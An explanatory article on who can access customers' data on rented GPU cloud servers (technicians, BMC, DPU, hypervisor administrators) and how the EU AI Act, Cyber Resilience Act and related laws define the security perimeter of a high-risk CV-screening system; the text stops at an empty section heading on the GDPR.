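# Shared GPU clouds and the security perimeter of high-risk AI systems: the place of the hosting company's staff and hypervisor

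## How a rented GPU is shared and who controls each layer

A GPU cloud rents out servers fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Customers use these servers over the internet and have no physical access to them. The hosting company, which rents out the servers, installs and repairs them and updates some of their software, so its staff have powers over the machines that customers lack. Many hosting companies also run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, including any AI model loaded there and the data the model is processing.

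Whether the hosting company's staff and hypervisor belong inside the security perimeter of a customer's AI system is partly a legal question. The European Union's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which are those with listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components of regulated products.

Suppose a company sells a system that screens CVs. Employers upload applications, a language model scores them, and a recruiter gets back a ranked list. This is a high-risk use under the AI Act, which calls the seller the "provider". Cloud firms are also called providers, so "system provider" here means the seller. The system provider owns no servers and rents eight GPUs, one full server of a common type, from a neocloud (a cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs). The neocloud owns the server but leases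 floor space from a data-centre owner, whose technicians swap failed parts. Staff at all three firms can therefore get access to the machine that holds the CVs, though the employers have probably heard only of the system provider.

### From the building up to the model

A technician in the building can cut the power, pull out a drive or plug in a device. Reshetova and Bilbao's guide for Linux kernel developers, *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, lists attackers who use exposed ports such as USB and attackers who alter a disk while the machine is off. A stolen drive may expose CVs and the model unless it is encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere. Reading the memory of a running server is harder and takes special equipment.

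Administrators usually restart servers remotely, through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small second computer on the main board that has its own network connection and works even when the server is off. They can also use it to change start-up settings, install firmware and operate the server's keyboard and screen. In NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the company's researchers took control of a BMC, changed the boot settings through the remote screen and got a command line on the server's operating system without any user's password. Secure Boot, which refuses to start unsigned software, was off on that machine, but the researchers confirmed that they could also switch it off from the BMC. An attacker with access at this level could keep that access even after the operating system is reinstalled, according to InfoQ's *BMC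 Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026), and ordinary security software can detect little of what happens there because it runs a level higher.

The next layer is the network card, which in GPU clouds is often a data processing unit (DPU), a card with its own processor and operating system. CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, puts one in every bare-metal server (a server rented out whole, with no hypervisor). The card handles routing and firewalling, separates the networks of different tenants (customers on shared infrastructure), and manages the server's start-up over the network. In one of NVIDIA's reference designs, the operator treats the tenant's server as untrusted. The card appears to that server as an ordinary network card, and the server cannot reach the card's management side.

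A DPU, by contrast, can read the server's memory directly. *BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system built on this ability. It watched tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the server, and it also worked on bare-metal servers, which inspection tools of this kind usually cannot reach. NVIDIA offers a security service that works on the same principle. According to its *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, the service needs no software on the server and does not violate privacy, because it extracts information only from kernel structures, the operating system's own records. But the guide also requires the service to run with privileges that allow "full-system DMA reads", which means it can read all of the server's memory directly. Even the kernel records can be sensitive, because they include the command lines that started each program, which the service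 reports and where careless engineers put passwords.

Servers have a hardware unit, the IOMMU, that can block this kind of memory reading by limiting which memory a device may touch. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, a newer deployment page, tells operators of bare-metal servers to turn the IOMMU off or set it to let devices through. The operating system controls that setting, so a tenant who runs its own operating system could presumably block the reading, while a tenant who takes the hosting company's image gets whatever setting comes with it. This doesn't mean that a given neocloud reads memory from its DPUs. CoreWeave's account of its own cards lists networking and security-policy tasks and mentions no memory inspection.

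Firmware is the built-in software of the main board, the GPUs and the cards. It runs before any operating system, so someone who can replace it can decide what starts afterwards. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a page of guidance for cloud operators, recommends verifying signatures at each stage of start-up, recording a fingerprint of everything loaded, and having a central service compare the fingerprints with known good values. That service belongs to the operator, and a tenant learns the result if the operator chooses to share it.

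The hosting company has its widest and easiest access at the hypervisor layer. When a virtual machine (the "guest") starts, the hypervisor sets aside part of the server's memory for it and creates a table that maps the guest's addresses to real locations. The table leaves out memory that belongs to other guests, so the guest cannot reach it. The table does not restrict the hypervisor, which can locate and read every guest's memory. As Reshetova and Bilbao put it, "traditionally the host has unlimited access to guest data". Red Hat's *Creating a Dump File of a Guest Virtual Machine's Core*, a page from the Linux company's troubleshooting manual, gives a single command that saves a guest's memory to a file.

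For the CV-screening system, that file would hold applications in plain text, scores, and probably the keys that decrypt the disk and the network traffic. Encrypting data in storage and in transit does not help here, because the processor needs the data unencrypted to work on it. The hypervisor can also read and write GPU memory. An administrator with enough privilege on the host can place text in the memory of a GPU assigned to a guest, and the guest will see it. The same person could therefore in principle alter a candidate's score or the model itself. The guest's own logs may not record any of this. Confidential computing, a set of processor features that encrypt or isolate a guest's memory, is designed to prevent this access.

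The guest operating system runs above the hypervisor, and its administrator can read everything the guest runs. Containers run on top of the guest operating system. Each packages an application with the libraries it needs, but containers on the same system share one kernel. Whoever administers that kernel can look into all of them, and NVIDIA warns that isolation between containers may be weaker than between virtual machines. Other firms' software may also run at this level. Kubernetes is the standard software for running containers across many servers, and CoreWeave's Kubernetes clusters include an endpoint-protection product from the security company CrowdStrike by default.

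The GPU driver carries the prompts and the model into the GPU. It runs with high privilege, so anyone who can replace it can copy or change the data passing through it. The top layer is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone who can read the weights can run the model elsewhere, and someone who can change them can affect its decisions, such as who gets an interview in a hiring system.

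### Who holds which layer

What the system provider rents determines how many of these layers it administers. It might rent a container on a server that other customers also use, a virtual machine with whole GPUs attached, or an entire server. It might instead send each CV to a managed inference service, where the hosting company runs the model and returns the output.

| Layer | Container on a shared server | Virtual machine with whole GPUs | Bare metal | Managed inference service |
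|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and technicians | Data-centre owner | Data-centre owner | Data-centre owner | Data-centre owner |
| BMC, DPU and firmware | Hosting company | Hosting company | Hosting company | Hosting company |
| Hypervisor | Hosting company, if there is one | Hosting company | None | Hosting company, if there is one |
| Operating system under the application | Hosting company | System provider | System provider, or hosting company where it maintains the image | Hosting company |
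| GPU driver | Hosting company | System provider | Whoever maintains the operating system | Hosting company |
| Container | System provider | System provider | System provider | Hosting company |
| Model weights | System provider | System provider | System provider | Hosting company, even if the system provider supplied them |

The table shows who administers each layer, but others may also have access, because whoever controls a lower layer can usually reach the ones above it. The system provider holds the weights in three of the four columns, but without confidential computing it does not have sole access to them in any column.

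"Bare metal" means that there is no hypervisor, but the term doesn't specify who runs the operating system. NVIDIA markets bare metal to tenants partly on privacy, saying that it gives the best isolation at the server level and significantly reduces the access that the operator may have, at the highest cost. That seems correct but incomplete. Without a guest, the operator can't use the command that saves a guest's memory, but it still controls the BMC and the DPU. NVIDIA's own software for managing such servers locks the tenant out of the management interfaces and leaves firmware updates to the operator, because another tenant will get the machine next. At CoreWeave, which runs containers directly on the hardware, the company also maintains the operating-system image and the GPU and network drivers, and the tenant can choose among published images and supported driver versions. A CV-screening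 company on that service would have no hypervisor beneath it but would still run on an operating system that its hosting company built.

### Splitting one GPU, and one server

A single GPU can also serve several customers. The method with the least isolation is time-slicing, in which workloads take turns on the whole chip. An administrator can configure one GPU to appear as four, for example, and assign each of these "replicas" to a different workload. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that replicas have no memory or fault isolation, so one workload's crash can take down the others, and the hardware does not keep their data separate. Red Hat recommends the method for development work and short bursts of demand.

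Hardware partitioning is stricter. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides one chip into up to seven instances. Each has its own share of the processing units and its own path through the memory system, including separate cache banks and memory controllers, so heavy load on one instance cannot slow another. Red Hat points out that the instances still share a GPU driver. NVIDIA also uses "time-sliced" for a kind of virtual GPU that it sells for virtual machines, in which each machine has exclusive use of its portion of GPU memory but takes turns using the processing units. A tenant told that its GPU is time-sliced therefore has to ask which kind is meant.

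With passthrough, the hypervisor gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. The IOMMU then confines the GPU to that machine's memory, so the GPU cannot read from other guests or from the host. The host can still access the GPU. If two tenants split an eight-GPU server four and four, their GPUs may also still be able to exchange data over the fast links between them, unless the operator partitions those links too.

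NVIDIA advises cloud operators to give each server to a single tenant where they can, because putting different tenants' virtual machines on one server is "inherently less secure". Where they cannot, it calls for a robust isolation mechanism, such as a hardened hypervisor or a DPU. It also says that tenants should never share the Kubernetes control plane that manages their clusters, though the virtual machines running several control planes can often share a physical host. Between tenants, the operator should wipe memory, erase local drives and restore all firmware to a known good state. NVIDIA sells both GPUs and DPUs, so it stands to gain from whole-server rentals and DPU use. But its guidance is consistent with Red Hat's ranking, which puts whole-GPU passthrough first for isolation, and researchers have found real failures of isolation between tenants.

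The CV-screening company follows this advice, perhaps without knowing it, by renting all eight GPUs. This keeps other customers off its server but does not limit the neocloud's own access. Every method in this list separates tenants from one another using a mechanism that the hosting company operates.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies describe the division of labour with a "shared responsibility model", usually drawn as a diagram. In the *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the company is responsible for the buildings and who may enter them, the servers, and the hypervisor and other host software. The customer is responsible for the guest operating system and everything above it. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* for clouds built on its designs assigns the lower layers to the operator in nearly the same words, then splits the rest between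 the tenant, who looks after the application, and the end user. The division also varies by product. The hosting company Cloud Temple publishes separate responsibility tables for virtual machines, managed Kubernetes and hosted language models, which are more useful to a customer than a single diagram.

These models set out whose job it is to fix or secure each part. CoreWeave repairs a failed driver on one of its servers, for example, while the tenant repairs its own failed container. The models are not much use for working out who can read the CVs. "Your data is your responsibility" means that the customer must set permissions and keep backups; it is not a statement about who has access. In these models, the hosting company's staff look after the lower layers, but the same people could also misuse those layers. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* lists the platform, compute, network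 and physical layers as the company's own but does not state which employees can get into them or what they could see there.

Elsewhere, CoreWeave does address access by its staff. Its page on what it manages, last changed on 3 December 2026, says it limits employees' access to customer data to "critical operations", and its security page adds that only authorized personnel can access the infrastructure, as needed and according to role. These commitments are meaningful, but they also imply that some staff have access, and a system provider would still want to know what counts as critical, who decides, and whether the customer is told afterwards. Civo's *GPU Cloud security* says more openly that the company operating a cluster "necessarily has some level of access" to the infrastructure. Civo is a hosting company that also sells private clouds, so it profits when customers worry about shared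 ones, but it gives customers good questions to ask. These include who has root access (full administrator rights) on the GPU servers, counting support staff and outside contractors, and what procedure governs emergency access.

The data-centre owner's technicians are even further removed from the tenant. Under CoreWeave's model, CoreWeave is responsible for physical security, which is convenient for customers because they can hold one firm to account. But when a neocloud leases its floor space, it answers for people whom another company hires and supervises, and with whom the tenant has no contract.

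### Trusted, or in scope

When people ask whether the hosting company is "inside the perimeter", they can mean two things. One is whether the company is trusted. In security engineering, a trusted party is one that could break the system's security if it turned dishonest or an attacker took it over, and that the design assumes will not do so. Calling a party trusted describes this dependence, not the party's character. The trust boundary separates what a system depends on in this way from what it defends itself against. Reshetova and Bilbao similarly explain that designers put the hypervisor outside the trusted part of a system because they want to depend on less software, not because they are accusing it of malice.

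The other meaning is that the security assessment covers the party. A party is in scope if the system provider has listed it in the risk assessment, set controls for it and collected evidence that the controls work. A shared responsibility model divides up the work, but it doesn't establish which parties could do harm or which ones the assessment covers.

Confusing the two meanings causes needless disagreement. InfoQ argues that the hardware management layer must become "part of the security boundary", meaning that organizations should monitor and protect it. Designers of confidential computing want the hypervisor outside the boundary, meaning that the safety of a guest's secrets should not depend on it. A system provider could follow both pieces of advice.

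If the company in the CV-screening example runs its model in an ordinary virtual machine, and its risk assessment names the neocloud's hypervisor administrators, cites an audit report on them and requires logs of what they do, those administrators are trusted and in scope. If the company switches to confidential computing and the protection works as designed, the secrecy of the CVs no longer depends on the administrators' honesty, but they remain in scope because the assessment has to explain why they can no longer read the CVs. The service's availability still depends on their honesty, because the host can deprive a guest of memory or processor time at any moment. Reshetova and Bilbao leave such attacks out of their threat model. The neocloud's sales staff are neither trusted nor in scope, assuming they have no login to any server.

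A risk assessment that stops at the contract with the neocloud leaves out the data-centre owner's technicians, who can still open the server and remove a drive. The system depends on them not to do so, although no one has decided to trust them. Including them in the assessment would not reduce their access, but it would give the system provider a reason to ask whether the drives are encrypted, where the keys are, and who is with the technician when the rack is open.

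## Where EU law draws the perimeter of a high-risk system

The AI Act does not mention hypervisors or data-centre technicians. Article 15 contains its cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, which binds the system provider, in the running example the company that sells CV screening. The neocloud has no duty under that article, so whether its staff are inside the perimeter depends on how far the system provider's duty extends, which the Act covers only briefly.

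Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, inputs crafted to mislead a model, and attacks on confidentiality.

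### Whether a rogue administrator is an "unauthorised third party"

Suppose an administrator at the neocloud has hypervisor access for repairs and uses it to raise a friend's score. This alters the system's output, a harm that Article 15 addresses. But the Act does not define "unauthorised" or "third party", and it is unclear whether the system provider must guard against the administrator.

Article 15 of the AI Act arguably does not cover the neocloud's administrator. The neocloud works for the system provider under a contract, and it gave the administrator the login. The definition of "third party" in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, excludes a firm that processes data on a customer's behalf and the people authorised to do that work. If the AI Act uses the term in the same way, Article 15 covers intruders but not the hosting company's staff, who count as insiders.

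The AI Act's own wording, though, suggests that a firm can have a contract with the system provider and still be a third party. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and its version of Article 25 deals with written agreements between the system provider and "the third party that supplies" tools, services or components. The GDPR comparison also weakens when an administrator oversteps, for example by changing a candidate's score when only permitted to repair the server. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, treats an employee who accesses data without authorisation, and for purposes other than the employer's, as a third party.

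The recitals tend to support the same reading. These are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which aren't binding on their own. Recital 76 of the Act (as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes the attackers as "malicious third parties" without specifying whether they had authorisation. A recital in the amending regulation refers to "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties", but this is a passing summary and so only weak evidence.

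A comparison with an outside attacker also favours the broad reading. Someone who steals the administrator's password is plainly unauthorised and could use the same command to the same effect. It would be odd if the system provider had to protect the scores from the thief but not from the administrator. The narrow reading is still arguable, because "unauthorised" in Article 15 describes the person and not the act, and lawmakers could have named insiders if they wanted to cover them. The courts have not had to settle the point because the requirement does not apply yet.

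It is also unclear whether "vulnerabilities" in Article 15 covers an administrator's use of a documented command to save a guest's memory to a file, since this exploits no bug. One could argue that the vulnerability is in the CV-screening system, because it leaves its secrets readable on a machine that someone else controls. A security engineer would probably agree, but a lawyer could dispute it.

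Copying is also harder to fit into the article than tampering, because an administrator who only reads the CVs alters nothing. Recital 76 covers attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", which would normally include secrecy, and Article 15 lists confidentiality attacks. However, the recital's example of such an attack is membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether somebody's data was in the training set, and this is quite different from dumping a server's memory. The difference may not matter much for the CVs, because data-protection law still applies to personal data that high-risk systems process. The model's weights usually lack this additional protection, so a system provider worried about their theft would rely more on reading the article broadly enough to cover copying.

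The Act is stricter about sensitive data, such as the records of candidates' ethnicity or health that the CV-screening company may need to test its system for discrimination. Data-protection law restricts the use of these records, but Article 4a permits such tests under several conditions. The European Union's amending regulation moved this provision from Article 10 and extended it to more companies. The company must strictly control and document access, only authorised people with confidentiality obligations may see the data, and the data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". The wording here is not limited to "unauthorised" parties, so on a literal reading the company could not run the test on a rented server at all, since uploading the data transfers it to the neocloud. A softer reading would exempt a contractor that acts only on the company's instructions.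 Even under that reading, an administrator who opened a memory dump out of curiosity would presumably put the company in breach of the condition.

### The infrastructure beneath the system

Recital 76 is also the Act's clearest statement on the layers below a high-risk system. It states that attackers can exploit weaknesses in "the AI system's digital assets or the underlying ICT [information and communications technology] infrastructure". It then says that system providers should take suitable measures, "also taking into account as appropriate the underlying ICT infrastructure".

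Under this wording, the infrastructure is separate from the system but still relevant to its security, so a rented server and its hypervisor would be in scope. The recital does not specify whether they may also be trusted. "As appropriate" gives the system provider some discretion. A company whose model runs on an isolated computer in its own office might reasonably write very little about infrastructure, but it is hard to see how the CV-screening company could leave out a hypervisor that can read both the CVs and the scores.

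The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, reached a compatible view while the Act was still a proposal. According to its report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), the requirement covers the AI system "as a whole", so the model and other components do not each have to meet it. The company should carry out a security risk assessment based on the system's design and combine established security practice with controls specific to AI. Because known methods for securing AI models have limits, the Centre accepts that a system may comply through measures taken outside the model. It also warns that some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply.

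That approach makes hosting more important, because a company that cannot make its model robust against every crafted input has to rely on surrounding controls, such as access restrictions and monitoring, many of which run on the rented server. If an administrator at the neocloud can switch them off, the company's argument for compliance depends on that administrator. But the report's phrase "as a whole" does not settle whether the system includes the hypervisor, because it contrasts the system with the parts inside it, such as the model, and the hypervisor is underneath.

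A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), covers the cybersecurity part of Article 15 in more detail. It came out of a pilot scheme in which prospective regulators helped Spanish companies work on compliance. The guide recommends that a company list its system's assets and the actors around them, work out which actors relate to which assets, identify the vulnerabilities, and then apply controls and review them periodically. For the CV-screening company, a hypervisor administrator would be an actor connected to nearly every asset.

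AESIA also counts tampering with hardware or computing infrastructure as a supply-chain attack, and warns that it can persist and be difficult to detect. It calls for "rigorous verification and validation of all elements of the supply chain". A tenant can't inspect the main board of a rented server, so it has to rely on evidence from the hosting company or the hardware to follow this advice. The guide also covers side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from a machine's power consumption, response times or electromagnetic emissions. A technician standing next to the server is well placed to measure its power consumption and emissions.

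AESIA's guide covers only measures specific to AI, and abuse of access by a cloud company's staff is mostly an ordinary security problem. For general security, AESIA refers readers to two international standards, ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security and ISO/IEC 27017 on controls for cloud services. The guide's annex on access policies has one part for the system provider and one for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, here the employer), but no separate part for a hosting company. This is consistent with the Act, which places the duty on the system provider and leaves the provider to obtain what it needs from its suppliers.

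Annex IV lists what the system provider's technical documentation must contain, including the hardware on which the system is meant to run, the system's architecture and its cybersecurity measures. It does not specifically require the provider to state who owns the hardware or who can log in to it. An entry reading "one server with eight GPUs" might satisfy the hardware item without giving an assessor any information about the neocloud.

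Such an entry would probably fall short of Article 11's more general rule that the documentation must give authorities and assessors the information they need to judge compliance. An assessor can't judge whether the scores are safe from tampering without knowing that another firm's administrators can reach them. The EU's amending regulation lets small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, provide the documentation in a simplified form that the Commission must design. The CV-screening company might well use that form, so what assessors learn about the administrators' access could depend on whether it includes a question about hosting.

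### What Article 55 adds for the most capable models

Article 55 is more explicit about infrastructure, but it applies to developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models on the market. Since August 2025, these developers have had to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. If the CV-screening company builds its product on such a model, the model's developer must comply with Article 55 and the company with Article 15.

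Lawmakers made infrastructure an object of protection in its own right in Article 55 but not in Article 15, so a system provider probably has no duty to secure the neocloud's data centre as such. Under recital 76, however, the provider should still take the infrastructure into account where appropriate. A central concern of Article 55 is that somebody could steal a powerful model, so every building that holds a copy matters, whereas Article 15 is mainly about whether a system in use can keep working as intended.

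Even for the models it covers, Article 55 doesn't settle whether its duty extends to the hypervisor. The words "physical infrastructure" naturally describe buildings, racks and servers, and so bring in the technicians who have physical access to them. Because a hypervisor is software, an argument that the duty covers its administrators would have to rely on the other half of the sentence, which concerns protecting the model itself. That argument is easy to make for a server without confidential computing, since the hypervisor can read the weights.

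The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025 to help these developers comply, requires signatories to define which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including insider threats. Its measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change a model's unreleased parameters. A hosting company's administrator may be able to do both, but it is debatable whether someone on another firm's payroll is the developer's "contractor", and the answer affects who vets that person and how.

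Technical standards are supposed to provide this sort of detail for high-risk systems. Those standards were late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the requirement.

### The new start dates

The European Union's amending regulation moves the start of the requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, which include CV screening. For systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them, the requirements now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation cites the delay to standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons.

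If the CV-screening company puts its system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk requirements will not apply to it unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation does not specify whether a change of hosting arrangement is a significant design change. Moving the same software from one neocloud's server to a similar server elsewhere probably isn't one, but replacing the company's own model server with a managed inference service seems more likely to be one.

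For product-linked systems, Article 15 may also apply in a reduced form. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to identify cases in which other EU product laws already give equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. Machinery no longer falls under the main regime, and the Commission will write equivalent requirements for AI into the EU's machinery regulation. A different regulation could therefore set the perimeter for an industrial robot's safety system than for a CV screening system.

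The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and could use them to explain the term "unauthorised third parties" and the role of infrastructure. The guidelines would not bind the courts, but system providers and assessors would probably follow them.

### The new link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The amending regulation also added Article 42(3), which connects Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act. That act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Under Article 42(3), a high-risk AI system that falls within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that act is "deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements" of Article 15.

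The shortcut applies only if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement that the product complies, covers the Article 15 requirements in question. It covers only cybersecurity, so the company still has to show accuracy and robustness separately. According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, the rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the AI Act repeats it to make it more visible without changing how the two laws interact.

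For a company that can use this route, the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a product largely determines the perimeter. The first question is whether the act covers the company's service.

The Commission answered this in guidance adopted on 27 July 2026, after publishing a draft in March. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding. It gives the act's main start date as 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 of the AI Act begins to apply to listed uses. The guidance appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 17 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026).

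The guidance separates software that users receive from software that they only reach over a network. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, an app that a user downloads and installs is a product, while a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of another product. Browser extensions count as products and ordinary websites do not. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, likewise reports that software that users access remotely is regularly outside the act.

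If employers use the CV-screening service entirely in a browser, it is most likely not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The new Article 42(3) then does not help the company, which has to satisfy Article 15 directly, even though that article's wording is uncertain. Many high-risk systems sold as online services will probably be in this position.

### The company's own software on someone else's server

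The result changes if the company also sells a browser extension that collects applications from a recruitment website and sends them for scoring. The extension is a product, and some of the software on the rented GPUs may be part of it. The Cyber Resilience Act calls this part "remote data processing".

*The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security firm Schutzwerk, sets out the guidance's three conditions, all of which must hold. The processing takes place at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions (not necessarily the main one) without it, and the manufacturer designed and developed the software or had this done under its responsibility. Orrick adds that "at a distance" typically means outside the user's own environment, with cloud computing as a typical example.

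The company's scoring software meets all three conditions. It runs in the neocloud's building, the extension can't produce a ranking without it, and the company wrote it. The neocloud's ownership of the server doesn't change this. Schutzwerk explains that a manufacturer's application on rented infrastructure can be part of the product, because the test does not depend on who operates the software. The scoring software and the extension must therefore both meet the act's requirements.

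The neocloud's hypervisor would be a dependency of the product rather than part of it, by analogy with Schutzwerk's example of a generic storage service from another firm. Such a service is normally not part of the product because the manufacturer didn't develop it, but it still matters for security, and the manufacturer has to assess it with due diligence proportionate to the risk. *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission publishes implementation guidance*, from the consultancy Thomas Murray, makes the same distinction and locates the duty of due diligence in Article 13(5) of the act. By the same reasoning, the server's firmware and any operating-system image that the neocloud maintains would also be dependencies.

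The boundary moves if the company stops running the model itself and sends each CV to a managed inference service. The software that produces the score then belongs to the hosting company. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act excludes "cloud services designed and developed outside the responsibility of a manufacturer", so the scoring would become a dependency, even though the extension would work the same for recruiters. The code that prepares the CVs and handles the results would still belong to the company and stay in the product.

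This test classifies software by who wrote it, but the practical risks depend on who or what has access. The scoring software is inside the product and the hypervisor is outside it, although the hypervisor can read and change everything the scoring software does. The assessment therefore can't safely leave out the hypervisor. Both are in scope as defined earlier, under different duties, but the company can't tell from the classification whether it may trust the hypervisor's administrators.

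The guidance is more helpful on how much risk a company may accept. As Schutzwerk reads it, the company must measure the remaining risk against a level of security appropriate for the product. On this reading, the company cannot show that it has dealt with a risk by citing only its own risk tolerance, costs or commercial strategy. A protected operating environment can be part of the product's intended use, provided the protection is real and documented. A note telling customers to use the product only on trusted networks does not replace authentication.

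The phrase "hosted in a trusted data centre" in the CV-screening company's file would have a similar weakness. The company would need supporting evidence, such as records of who can use the hypervisor and how the neocloud monitors them. If that evidence is poor, saying that confidential computing was too expensive would not be enough by itself. Orrick notes that where available measures can't adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or purpose. The guidance does not require confidential computing for every product on a rented server, because the standard is proportionate to the risk.

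The remote data processing requirements in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also do not extend to managing the security of the manufacturer's networks and information systems as a whole. The act leaves cloud computing services to Directive (EU) 2022/2555, usually called NIS2, which imposes security duties on hosting companies that operate in the EU and are at least medium-sized. A neocloud could therefore be answerable to a regulator for controlling its administrators well without having to give the CV-screening company any proof that it does, unless a contract or another law requires it.

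Commentators appear to differ on whether a manufacturer's update service falls inside the boundary. Orrick reports that infrastructure for distributing security updates is an internal system of the manufacturer and not remote data processing. Schutzwerk applies the test to a manufacturer's own service for sending updates to devices and concludes that it is likely part of the product. The two may have different arrangements in mind, so a company that sends new versions of its extension from a rented server should check the guidance itself before choosing either answer. Orrick also notes that the Commission may later issue guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together.

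Switching from rented GPUs to managed inference could count as a "substantial modification" of the product. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a software update may qualify if it materially changes the product's boundaries or dependencies in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, for instance by altering data flows. The law treats a substantially modified product as new, so the manufacturer has to assess its conformity again. The manufacturer can reduce the risk of a second assessment by covering the possible switch in the first, which means examining a hosting arrangement it does not yet use.

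One part of the act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. The first warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware. Schutzwerk explains this as being reasonably certain after an initial assessment. If an intruder took over the neocloud's hypervisor and altered the scoring software behind the extension, the CV-screening company would probably have to report it. But the company's own logs might contain no trace of the intrusion, so the 24 hours might not begin until the neocloud told the company about it.

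## What a hosting company must disclose and what it publishes

Four EU laws could require the neocloud to disclose something about its staff and hypervisor: the AI Act, the GDPR, the NIS2 directive and, where the customer is a financial firm, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The CV-screening company mainly needs to know who can physically access the server, what stops people from reading its memory through the hypervisor, and how the neocloud vets the staff who administer it. The laws differ in how much of this they cover and in who receives the information.

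### The written agreement under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the AI Act covers firms that supply "tools, services, components, or processes that are used or integrated" in a high-risk system. The current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, requires the supplier and the system provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give so that the provider can comply fully with the Act.

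A rented GPU server is probably a "service" used in the system, though this is debatable. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, counts cloud computing among the inputs to a high-risk system, but his example is a cloud company that hosts AI models and offers tools for adapting them. That resembles managed inference, which the article surely covers. For plain hosting, he points to Recital 88, which describes inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". This phrase could support a narrower reading, because a server isn't incorporated into the software that runs on it. A very broad reading would also cover the electricity supplier. However, the article covers services that are "used or integrated", so "used" should add something to "integrated", and a recital can't override an article.

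Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider "concerning that system". A neocloud that sells GPU hours on standard terms, without knowing what its customers run, would then owe nothing under Article 25(4). He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their marketing or conduct showed that they knew of and accepted such a use. Both limits are recommendations and do not appear in Article 25(4). Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow duty, is among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, though the views are Schnurr's own. The CV-screening company can avoid much of this argument by naming its high-risk system in its contract with the neocloud.

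Even a supplier covered by Article 25(4) need only provide what is necessary for a specific obligation. Schnurr suggests that the more an input affects the system's risks, the more the system provider may ask about it. By that test, the provider could ask a lot about the hypervisor. He also thinks the supplier should at least hand over relevant information that the system provider can't reasonably get for itself. That covers nearly everything below the guest operating system. Recital 76's reference to the underlying infrastructure also supports this argument. But Article 25(4) mentions none of the three subjects, so the system provider would have to negotiate for each.

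The neocloud might answer that the details are trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. According to Schnurr, however, recital 88 extends the same principle to suppliers generally, and ordinary trade-secret law applies anyway.

The data-centre owner is harder to reach because it has no contract with the CV-screening company. Schnurr proposes passing information along the chain, with the neocloud obtaining what is needed from the data-centre owner. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely addresses these earlier links. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain among the Commission's plans.

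### What the GDPR adds for personal data

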